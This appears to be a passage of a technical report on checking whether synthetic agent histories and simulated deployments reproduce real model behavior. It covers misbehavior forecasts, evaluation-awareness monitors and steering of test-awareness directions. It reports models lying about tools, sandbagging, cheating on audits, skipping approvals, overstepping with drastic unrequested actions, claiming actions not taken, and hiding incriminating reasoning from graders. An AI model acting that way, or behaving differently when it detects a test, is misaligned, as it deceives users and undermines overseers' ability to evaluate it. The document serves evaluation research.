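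A tester who compares rates can also miss differences in behaviors they didn't think to count. Suppose that after real prefixes, an agent next proceeds in 50% of cases, asks the user in 30%, makes a backup in 15% and stops in 5%. After synthetic prefixes, the shares are 50%, 15%, 30% and 5%. A tester who counted only how often the agent proceeds would find no difference, but the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, is 15 percentage points. For free text, the tester can turn each response into a vector and run a two-sample test, as with activations.

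### Which SynAE scores compare behavior

SynAE, the framework for scoring synthetic agent histories, has many metrics, but only two compare how agents perform on real and synthetic data.

| SynAE metrics | What they compare | Use agents' results? |
|---|---|---|
| Validity rate | Each instruction with the tool calls and output supplied for it | No |
| Precision, recall and embedding distance | The meaning of real and synthetic text | No |
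| Attribute, tool-use and planning match | Lengths, topics and patterns of tool calls in the two datasets | No |
| Diversity scores | Examples within a dataset | No |
| Task Difficulty Difference | Agents' success rates on real and synthetic tasks | Yes |
| Ranking Divergence | The order of the agents by success on each | Yes |

The tool-use metrics count the tool calls already in each dataset. Whatever produced the dataset made those calls, so the metrics don't measure the behavior of the agents under test.

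Wang and colleagues calculate Task Difficulty Difference by taking the absolute difference between each agent's success rates on the real and synthetic tasks, then averaging over the agents. If three agents score 90%, 70% and 50% on real tasks and 80%, 75% and 45% on synthetic ones, the result is (10 + 5 + 5)/3, or 6.7 points. Ranking Divergence is the correlation between the agents' rankings on the two sets of tasks, so higher is better despite the name. In this example it is 1 because the rankings are the same. But the researchers used only three agents, and two unrelated rankings of three agents match exactly one time in six.

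Scores that compare only the data can disagree sharply with scores based on agents' performance. For a set of tourist-attraction conversations, Wang and colleagues generated one synthetic version without showing the generator any real examples. Only 4% of its outputs lay close to a real output, but agents' success rates on it differed from their rates on the real data by an average of 3.3 points, less than for any of the sets made by masking words, duplicating conversations or supplying examples. In another set, which repeated a single real conversation, 99% of the outputs lay close to a real one, but success rates differed by 18.3 points, the largest gap in the comparison.

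The two agent-based metrics also gave conflicting results. Ranking Divergence was 0.5 for the set made without examples and 1 for the repeated conversation. Neither metric shows whether agents fail in the same way on both sets. A tester interested in misconduct would need to replace success rates with misconduct rates.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues made this kind of comparison on real traffic with a resampling method they call deployment simulation. They had an unreleased model respond to prefixes from its predecessor's traffic and used graders to measure the share of responses with a given misbehavior. That share was their forecast for the new model. After the release, they used the same graders to measure how often the misbehavior occurred in real use.

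Roughly 700,000 of the study's 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations came from GPT-5.4, and 200,000 came from each of three earlier models. A GPT-5 model checked only the last assistant turn of each conversation for 20 categories of behavior. Eleven categories covered disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment and extremism. The other nine included lying about tools, fabricating facts and calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search.

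The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team inspected the real rates, so they made these final forecasts without knowing the outcome. Their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Measuring the size of a miss

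Williams and colleagues mainly report the symmetric multiplicative error:

E = max(predicted/observed, observed/predicted)

An error of 1 means a perfect forecast, and predicting half or double the true rate gives an error of 2. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the observed rate was 35.2, so the forecast was too low by a factor of about 21.

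Which forecast looks worst depends on how error is measured. For fabricated facts, the forecast was 127.2 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 322.3. The absolute error was 195 per 100,000, compared with 33.5 for calculator hacking, but the multiplicative error was only 2.5. Williams and colleagues preferred the multiplicative measure because they cared most about errors that greatly change how common a harm is expected to be.

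A count of zero would make the ratio infinite, so the researchers replaced each observed share K/N with (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of cases and N is the number of responses. Zero cases in 100,000 responses then gives a rate of about 0.5 per 100,000.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across the forecasts. Over 60 combinations of category and model, the predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But GPT-5.4's observed rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000, so a forecast that did little more than separate common behaviors from rare ones would also correlate strongly. A better test is whether the simulation outperforms simpler forecasts.

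### Comparisons with simpler forecasts

OpenAI's existing tests include Challenging Prompts, real prompts chosen because earlier models misbehaved on them. These cover nine of the 20 categories. Over three releases, the real rates in these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

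Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts were in extremism, where every model scored zero and the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right for 9 of 10 large changes and Challenging Prompts for 7. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right for 20 and Challenging Prompts for 16. Testers learn which changes were large only after release, so the simulation's 92% overstates how reliable its forecasts are before release.

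The simplest forecast assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The simulation did not beat it overall. For this comparison, the researchers scored each forecast rate p by its negative log-likelihood:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N

A lower score means the forecast made the observed count more likely. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and a test for an advantage gave a p-value of 0.66.

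Three categories account for much of this result:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 observed | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

All rates are per 100,000 responses. The simulation predicted the large increase in lying about tools almost exactly, whereas using the previous rate as the forecast would have missed it. But the simulation predicted that the other two behaviors would become rarer, and both became more common. It had a smaller multiplicative error than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 cases where a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 cases where the rate changed less.

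The researchers had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which weakened the previous-rate forecast and made the simulation look better by comparison. Before they corrected this, the simulation had a better average score than that forecast, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.20). They also fixed a mistake that had weakened the forecasts from Challenging Prompts, which raised the p-value for the simulation's advantage over those forecasts from 0.006 to 0.047. They made these corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmatory.

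### Separating prefix error from environment error

A forecast can fail because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the simulation runs the model differently from the real product. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having the model also respond to prefixes from its own conversations.

Write r(5.4→5.2) for GPT-5.4's misbehavior rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes, r(5.4→5.4) for its rate on its own prefixes, and r(5.4) for its rate in real use. Then

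r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4)/r(5.4)]

The left side is the full forecast error. The first bracketed factor is the prefix error, because the model and the simulated environment are the same and only the source of the prefixes differs. The second is the environment error, because the model and the source of the prefixes are the same. This error can come from differences such as server settings or unrealistic tools.

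The two errors can cancel or compound. If the older prefixes double the rate and the simulated environment halves it, the forecast is correct. If both double the rate, the forecast is four times too high. The symmetric error is 2 for each part in both cases, so the tester needs the original ratios to tell whether each part raised or lowered the rate.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment accounts for a factor of at least 8 in the error on calculator hacking (20.7/2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate responses and the production software. They have since addressed this difference.

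The same reasoning applies when a tester compares synthetic prefixes with real ones. Suppose the agent skips a backup in 6% of real sessions, 9% of new responses to the same real prefixes, and 9% of responses to synthetic prefixes. The test environment caused the whole increase, since the rate in testing is 9% with either kind of prefix. A tester who compared the synthetic result only with the original sessions would wrongly blame the synthetic text. New responses to real prefixes are therefore the right comparison for judging the text, even though the logs already contain a response to each real prefix.

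A tester can partly correct for an environment error that affects successive models equally. GPT-5.2's real harassment rate was 56.0 per 100,000, while the simulations gave 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Multiplying the real rate by 36.5/37.6 gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, which is closer to the observed rate of 63.4 than the uncorrected 36.5. For sexual content, the same correction makes the forecast worse, lowering it from 92.1 to 81.4 when the observed rate was 110.2.

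The prefix error here was fairly small even though GPT-5.2 had written the earlier assistant turns. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 come from the same family, and these rates pool conversations of all lengths, so they don't show how GPT-5.4 would respond late in a session that a very different model had written.

### Signs of evaluation awareness

The researchers also checked whether replayed conversations made GPT-5.2 more aware of being tested. They had a copy of the model classify complete transcripts as tests or real use, and they ran two monitors on the reasoning behind the responses. One monitor checked for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and the other checked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

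Williams and colleagues give these rates for real use, simulated use and conventional tests:

| Source | Classified as a test | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100.00% | 0% | 29.06% |
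| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The simulated conversations were close to the real ones on every measure, and slightly less likely to show awareness. The stated-awareness rates correspond to about 54 real conversations and 21 simulated ones, out of roughly 300,000 each. Even the gap between 5.38% and 5.12% is larger than chance would normally produce in samples this large, but it is very small compared with the rates for conventional tests.

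The close match is partly a result of the design, because GPT-5.2 responded to prefixes from its own conversations, so both sets had the same kinds of users, topics and earlier turns. The result doesn't show what would happen with another model's prefixes or with histories that testers wrote. The classifier also had to choose between "test" and "real use", so it could give a real and a simulated conversation the same label even if it could have told them apart side by side.

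The low rates in simulated conversations show that regenerating a response doesn't by itself make the model treat a conversation as a test. The classifier's reasoning suggests that much of the difference from conventional tests came from format cues, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file named "solution.py". Real conversations that the classifier mistook for tests often involved schoolwork or users trying out the model.

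### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replaying the text of a coding session doesn't restore the files and servers that the agent's tools access. Rebuilding all of them may be impossible, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tool results. They worked with about 120,000 internal coding sessions for which OpenAI had the full state of the code. GPT-5.4 had produced the original sessions, GPT-5.5 wrote the new endings, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator could use several resources:

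- The original session, so that a repeated command got the same result and a similar command got a plausible variation. This also preserved real failures, such as a lost connection.
- A copy of the code from the time of the session, in which the simulator could run commands that needed no outside access.
- A database of real tool calls and results from other sessions.
- Read-only access to network services, to find out what they would probably have returned.

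A GPT-5.4 judge compared the real and simulated endings of each session for realism. With all these resources, the realism win rate rose from 11.6% to 49.5%. Each resource the researchers tested raised the win rate on its own, and combining them raised it further.

A rate of 49.5% is almost what guessing would produce, but the researchers had revised the simulator's instructions over eight rounds to improve this score. They also strengthened the judge between rounds, which makes the result more convincing than it would be with a fixed judge. The real and simulated endings came from different models, which could have moved the score in either direction.

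The original session helps the simulator most when the new model issues nearly the same commands as the old one. When the new model does something different, such as trying to delete a server that the old model never touched, the session contains little for the simulator to copy. A tester looking for new kinds of misconduct therefore has to rely on the simulator most in cases where the original session provides the least evidence.

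OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with simulated tools, its misbehavior rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones. This is better evidence than the judge's choices that the simulated tools preserve what the tester wants to measure, though wide error bars could still hide moderate differences.

OpenAI later used the method to compare two models before an internal release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol. The same grader judged both models from their reasoning. The card also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so the grader may have missed more of Astra's misbehavior, which could explain some of the drop.

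### What a single response leaves out

Deployment simulation regenerates one response per prefix, although in the coding sessions that response can include many tool calls. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. However, their graders labeled only the final response, and some behaviors take several turns to appear.

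Suppose an agent asks permission before deleting a file in 80% of cases and deletes it without asking in the other 20%, after both real and synthetic prefixes. Comparing only the next response shows no difference. But if real users refuse half the requests and simulated users always agree, the agent deletes the file in 60% of real sessions and 100% of simulated ones.

Harm can also build up over a sequence of actions that each look acceptable. An agent might copy a private file, rename it and later upload a folder that contains it. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and began monitoring whole sessions. It recommends that tests match the length of real sessions and that safety checks account for what a series of actions is leading to. In its mental-health tests for GPT-6 Astra, a simulated user responds to the model over a long conversation,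 and the grader checks every reply because some problems appear only in long exchanges.

If the conversation continues, the simulated user becomes another source of error. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of a customer-service agent at the bank Nubank. For each version, it compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 that used simulated customers and tools. A judge model scored both sets for five kinds of failure.

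The simulated scores ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. Their correlation with the real scores was 0.74, which is weak evidence with only four versions. If the scores were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur about a quarter of the time. The simulated failure scores could also be well off, differing from the real scores by 0.119 for the worst version.

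The simulated customers wrote far more than real ones. In 89.0% of real conversations, the customer's messages totaled 50 words or fewer, compared with 22.4% of simulated ones. Simulated conversations were also more than twice as likely to have at least eight customer turns. A tester studying long sessions could therefore mistake the simulator's extra words and turns for an effect of the agent.

Nubank used simulation to choose changes to a new agent, which then resolved 4.9 percentage points more live cases without human help than an older agent did. This result shows that the process led to a useful product, but it doesn't validate the simulated differences between versions of the new agent, because the live test compared the new agent with the older one. Some of the researchers also work for the company that makes the simulator.

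### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside testers rarely have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with prefixes from 100,000 WildChat conversations, which users of older OpenAI models had agreed to make public. They tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

The average multiplicative error was 2.44 with WildChat conversations, compared with 1.75 with recent private ones. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat estimates also correctly identified which model would misbehave less, where guessing would give 50%. Outside testers usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment categories from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

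*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. About 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat prefixes at about the rate seen in real use, although the model that wrote the original conversations had not behaved that way, so old prefixes can elicit failures specific to a new model.

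The forecasts were much worse for behaviors related to agent work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these six categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. But the average error over all misalignment categories was only 3.6, so the figure of 37 probably reflects a few extreme cases or a different way of averaging.

WildChat is also a poor source of long-run states. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Even if a tester selected the longest conversations, few would contain the tool results, summaries and stored notes of an agent session.

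Models can rank in nearly the same order on synthetic and real prefixes. Sheahan and Carroll had a GPT-5.4 judge look for any misaligned behavior in responses to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For 11 models, they compared the resulting order with published results from Petri, which uses invented scenarios. The two methods ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may be measuring general quality, since a model that follows instructions poorly can do badly on either. Similar rankings therefore don't show that any particular behavior occurs as often after synthetic prefixes as after real ones.

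### Behaviors too rare to appear in the sample

The chance of seeing at least one case of a behavior with true rate p in n independent responses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behavior occurs once in 10 million responses, a million samples have only about a 9.5% chance of containing a case. To have a 95% chance, the tester needs about 3/p samples, where p is the rate of the behavior, or 30 million in this example. By the same rule, finding no cases in 100,000 responses rules out only rates above about 3 per 100,000, at 95% confidence.

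Comparing two rates takes more data than finding one case. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a behavior is twice as common after synthetic prefixes as after real ones, a tester needs about 25 cases of it in the real set and 50 in the synthetic set. If the real rate is 1 in 100,000, the tester must sample about 2.5 million responses for each set. OpenAI says its simulations could not be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

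A behavior that nobody has defined yet is even harder to find. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would notice any new kind of misbehavior that appeared at least ten times. In about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, a behavior would almost certainly appear that often if it occurred at a rate of about 2.9 per 100,000, or 20 expected cases. The search found nothing new above that rate. The main evidence that it would notice ten cases is a single example, calculator hacking, which the researchers showed it would have caught before GPT-5.1's release.

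One remedy, which Williams and colleagues leave for future work, is to sample risky prefixes more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose 1 prefix in 1,000 contains a password, and the model leaks the password in 1 of every 1,000 of those. A million prefixes chosen at random would produce one leak on average. If the tester instead samples 100,000 prefixes that contain passwords, about 100 leaks will appear. Multiplying the measured leak rate by the share of prefixes that contain passwords gives the overall rate, 1 in a million. This method misses leaks in situations the tester didn't think to include.

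A tester can create as many risky synthetic states as they want, but this doesn't show how often such states occur in real use. Suppose an agent leaks a password in 5% of synthetic states and would do so at the same rate in similar real ones. There will be one leak per 200,000 sessions if such states occur in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, but one per 20 million if they occur in 1 of every million. The tester needs real usage data to choose between these estimates, even if the synthetic states affect the model exactly as real ones would.

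## Whether a detected difference changes what the model does

A tester who measures both activations and behavior can find a difference in both, in neither, or in only one. The table gives an example of each. A match here means the difference is within a margin the tester chose in advance.

| Activation measure | Behavior | Example | What a tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | Nayan and colleagues compared runs of 120 identical harmless prompts, whose activations match apart from rounding. Compliance rates differed by at most one response in 120. | The synthetic states can stand in for real ones when testing these behaviors. |
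| Differs | Differs | Xiong and colleagues' rewritten prompts looked more like deployment to a probe, and deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points. | The two sets affect the model differently. The measured activation difference may not be the cause. |
| Differs | Matches | Nguyen and colleagues shifted a model's activations along a test direction, and its deliberate underperformance barely changed. | The difference had no detectable effect on this behavior. It could still affect others. |
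| Matches | Differs | Rewording made a Gemma model much worse at recognizing evaluation prompts, but Nayan and colleagues' probe still separated them almost perfectly. | The activation measure missed something, or the cause lies outside the model. |

If the model's behavior differs but a probe detects no difference, the activations may still differ in another direction or at another layer, because a probe reads only one direction at one layer. The tester should also check whether the sampling settings differed or tools returned different results after the prefix.

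### Differences that matter only in rare situations

A difference that appears only in activations is the hardest result to interpret, because the sampled responses may not include the situation in which it matters. Suppose a coding agent's activations look more test-like in synthetic states than in real ones, but the agent asks permission before deleting a file 80% of the time in both. When it finds an administrator's password, however, it misuses the password in 10% of real sessions and only 1% of synthetic ones. If one state in 2,000 contains a password, a sample of 1,000 real states will contain 0.05 cases of misuse on average. The tester will almost certainly see no misuse in either set and miss the tenfold difference.

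The tester can look for this difference by adding the same password file to 500 real and 500 synthetic states. The tester would then expect 50 misuses in the real set and 5 in the synthetic set. However, the file may make the real states look like tests, which would shrink the gap.

A model might also change its behavior only when it is nearly certain that it is not being tested. Kissane and colleagues suggest the threshold could be 99% confidence or higher. Such a model would behave equally well in two synthetic states that left it 60% and 95% sure the session was real, but could behave differently in a real session that left it 99.5% sure. A tester who improved the synthetic states from 60% to 95% would see no change and might wrongly conclude that recognition doesn't affect behavior.

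### Why the model may not use a readable signal

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about whether it is being tested, but not that the model uses that information. Suppose the activations consisted of two numbers. One determines whether the model refuses a request. The other is 1 in tests and 0 in real use, but nothing later in the model depends on it. A probe that reads the second number would have an AUROC of 1, but changing that number would not affect the model's answers.

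Steering tests whether a direction affects the model. While the model runs, the researcher adds a vector to its activations at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation vector, v is the direction, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. If the model uses the direction, pushing toward "test" should change its behavior, and pushing toward "deployment" should usually change it the other way. The researcher also adds random vectors of the same length to measure how much any disturbance of that size changes the behavior, and runs unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic, to check whether the model still works normally.

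The result also depends on what the researcher asks the model to do. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) separates steering a model's judgment from steering its behavior. To test judgment, the researchers steer only the tokens of a transcript and measure how the model answers a yes-or-no question about it. To test behavior, they steer the whole prompt and the model's response. They use both because the results can differ.

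### What steering toward "test" changed

Four studies steered models along test directions, with results that seem to conflict until one compares what they measured.

| Study | Model | Layers steered | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nayan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B, Qwen3 8B | One | Ability to tell test transcripts from real ones | AUROC changed by at most 0.017 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | One | Recovery of accuracy after an instruction to underperform | Less than 5% |
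| Heidari and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B | One | Stated test awareness, from 0 to 3 | Rose by up to about 1.5, 0.7 and 0.2 |
| Nayan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Three | Ability to tell transcripts apart; success of harmful requests | AUROC fell by 0.123; success rose by 7.5 percentage points |
| Donnelly and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B, trained to mark suspected tests | Six | Share of answers to harmful requests with the mark | Rose from 5.0% to 40.8% |

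A push at one layer barely affected how well three models classified transcripts, with a change of at most 0.017. This tested the models' judgment, so it does not show whether the push made them act more or less safely.

Nguyen and colleagues did measure performance on a task. Llama answered 58.6% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, but only 15.6% when instructed to underperform. They measured how much of this loss steering reversed:

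recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

A recovery of less than 5% means accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points at most. Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%, raising accuracy to about 51%. The researchers suggest that Llama does not use its representation of testing to underperform on these questions. But the prompt told it to underperform, so it could do so without detecting whether it was in a test. The same representation might matter in a model that decided for itself when to hide an ability.

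The researchers also tried features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into parts people can often label. The best feature recovered 25% of the lost accuracy, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%. Some of the recovery may therefore come from disrupting the instruction to underperform, without changing whether the model represents its situation as a test.

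Heidari and colleagues measured what models wrote about being tested. They built their direction from sentences that mention either a user or an evaluator, so adding it may make a model write about evaluators without changing how it does the task. A model can therefore mention tests more often without getting better at recognizing them or changing whether it follows an instruction to underperform.

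The strength of the push also varied between the studies. At a strength of 1, the vector that Heidari and colleagues added was as long as the model's average activation vector. Large pushes sometimes made Qwen3 32B return empty responses. Nguyen and colleagues scaled their probe directions to a length of 1 and used strengths of up to 1, so their push may have been much weaker.

The three-layer result is ambiguous. At positive strength, the test direction lowered Llama's AUROC from 0.676 to 0.552, while a random vector left it at 0.685. At negative strength, the test direction gave 0.601 and a random vector gave 0.608, so almost any change of that size may have impaired the judgment. The test direction affected how often Llama called transcripts tests more specifically. At negative strength, it lowered the share of test transcripts that Llama labeled as tests from 78.7% to 51.8%, whereas the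 random vector raised it to 84.9%.

Nayan and colleagues conclude that a push has to cover several layers to affect behavior. But they tested one layer in Gemma and Qwen models and three layers in Llama, so the difference could come from the model rather than the number of layers. Surprisingly, pushing Llama toward "test" made harmful requests succeed more often, and pushing it toward "deployment" made them succeed less often, so a tester can't assume that a model always behaves better when its activations look more test-like.

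Steering a model along a direction can change its behavior even when the direction predicts that behavior poorly. On real user requests, one of Donnelly and colleagues' directions predicted the test mark with an AUROC of 0.477, no better than guessing. When they pushed activations along that direction at six layers, the share of answers with the mark rose from 14.8% to 37.5%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 0.9%. Because steering can move activations further than they normally vary, the tester still has to measure whether real and synthetic states differ along that direction, and by how much.

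### When steering affects behavior directly

Steering can also mislead by changing the behavior through something other than test awareness. The model in the earlier example has a refusal number and a test number. If the researcher built the test direction from prompts in which tests contained more harmful requests, both numbers would be higher for tests. Adding the direction would then raise the refusal number and make the model refuse more, even though the test number had no effect.

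*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* found such an overlap in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. The researchers identified the neurons, the individual units inside a layer, whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the model's reasoning. When they fixed these neurons at their average activity in the other sentences, the model mentioned tests far less often and refused fewer harmful requests.

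The drop in mentions of a test explained little of the drop in refusals. On questions where the model didn't mention a test whether or not the neurons were held fixed, fixing 30,000 of these neurons still lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%. Fixing the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

The researchers then repeated the change but preserved whatever the neurons contributed along a separate refusal direction. This overlap with the refusal direction accounted for 48% to 57% of the drop in refusals, depending on the number of neurons, and the missing remarks accounted for 4% to 10%. The remaining 39% to 47% could come from weaker unstated awareness or from other internal changes. The overlap could be larger than measured, because a single direction may not capture everything that leads the model to refuse.

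A control with random vectors would not reveal this problem, since a random vector is unlikely to have much overlap with refusal. The tester can instead remove the overlap before steering:

v′ = v − (v · r)r

Here v is the test direction, r is the refusal direction scaled to a length of 1, and v′ is v with the part along r removed. For example, if v is (0.6, 0.8) and r is (1, 0), then v′ is (0, 0.8). If steering with v affects refusal but steering with v′ does not, the overlap between v and r probably caused the effect.

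An internal difference that looks harmless at one size may affect behavior at a larger one. On a set of harmful agent tasks, holding 1,000 neurons fixed greatly reduced the model's remarks about tests but hardly changed how often it refused. Holding more neurons fixed reduced refusals.

### What happened when tests became more realistic

If models behave well because they recognize tests, more realistic tests should reveal more misbehavior. The results so far point in different directions.

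When Kissane and colleagues made their coding audits more realistic, Claude Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate did not change significantly. But they ran only 50 audits in each condition, too few to rule out a moderate change. If about half of the audits in each condition involved cheating, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 20 percentage points either way. The judge could still usually tell the more realistic audits from real sessions. The cheating rate rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for cheating on such tasks, but the margin of error was again wide.

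Ahlqvist and colleagues had judge models score each audit for concerning behavior, a broad measure of misalignment. When they refined the auditor's actions to be more realistic, the average score rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. On about 50 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.23 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These changes don't isolate the effect of recognition, because refinement also changed what happened in the audits. For every model, the audits became longer, more gradual and less openly about wrongdoing. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behavior in the original audits was taking drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It tended to do this when it had documents proving wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stop and couldn't reach a person. The refined audits didn't create that situation, so GPT-5.5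 raised its concerns through normal channels.

The same changes gave the Claude models new ways to misbehave. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm when a plausible user made it part of routine work. In the original audits, the harm was explicit and the model refused. Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have taken actions it had not, and more often skipped required approvals. The longer audits gave it more chances to do this, and the more realistic system prompts introduced the approval steps.

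Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed more concerning behavior in an earlier version of the experiment. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that ordinary audits may underestimate these models' misbehavior because the models recognize the audits. That may be partly true, but subtler requests and longer tasks could produce the same increase in a model that never considered whether it was being tested.

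Running the model in a real coding harness changed the environment more than it changed the scenario. Concerning behavior rose slightly for most models, with the largest increase in Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 0.31 to 0.41. It fell slightly for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of recognition, because a real harness also changes the tools and instructions available to the model.

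Google DeepMind researchers used Gram, an auditing system similar to Petri, to test whether Gemini agents would sabotage their work. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. A nudge is part of the task, so removing it can reduce sabotage whether or not the agent recognizes a test. The original rate may have overstated how often the agents would sabotage their work in ordinary use, but this result doesn't show how much of the decrease came from realism.

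### Changing one cue at a time

To isolate the effect of recognizing a test, the tester has to keep the task and the available actions the same and change only a cue about testing. Even a small change in wording can alter the task. Nayan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B 2,587 pairs of requests that differed only in whether they described the situation as real or hypothetical. Clear refusals fell from 16.5% for the real versions to 10.7% for the hypothetical ones. But a model can reasonably treat a hypothetical request as less dangerous without thinking it is being tested.

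The tester should also include the opposite cue. In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues added different statements to 200 harmful requests and averaged the results over 35 models:

| Added statement | Share of requests the models complied with |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| Academic framing | 18.1% |
| This is a real situation | 12.2% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

The statement that the situation was real lowered compliance slightly more than the statement about a grader did, so the grader result alone does not show that awareness of a test makes models more cautious. Both statements may have made the models more careful by raising the apparent stakes. Grading by a simple keyword search hid most of the effect, because it put all four rates between 17.3% and 18.1%.

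Cues that seem equivalent can also have different effects. Donnelly and colleagues' model almost stopped using its test mark when told that the session was not an evaluation. But telling it that it was in deployment had little effect on a standard knowledge test, where it still marked 98.3% of its answers. A developer can test a deployed model, so the deployment statement did not rule out an evaluation.

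A tester can apply these lessons to a long-run state as follows:

1. Choose one feature that appears only in the synthetic states, such as a formatting tag.
2. Make two copies of each real state. Add the tag to one, and make a neutral edit of the same length at the same place in the other.
3. Keep the user's request, the tools and the permissions the same in all three versions.
4. Record activations just before the response, then generate several responses from each version and grade them without showing the grader which version they came from.
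5. Steer the tagged version to cancel the change in activations that the tag caused, and generate responses again.

The comparison should cover a single response, or use tools that return the same results for the same commands, so that differences in the tools don't add to the tag's effect.

Suppose that, with the task held constant, the agent deletes files without permission in 12% of responses to the original states, 12% after the neutral edit and 6% after the tag, and that only the tag moves the activations toward "test". If canceling the shift along the test direction brings the rate back to about 12%, and a random shift of the same size does not, that direction probably accounts for much of the tag's effect on behavior. If the rate stays at 6%, the tag is affecting the agent in some other way, and a synthetic state with a perfect probe score could still produce the wrong behavior.
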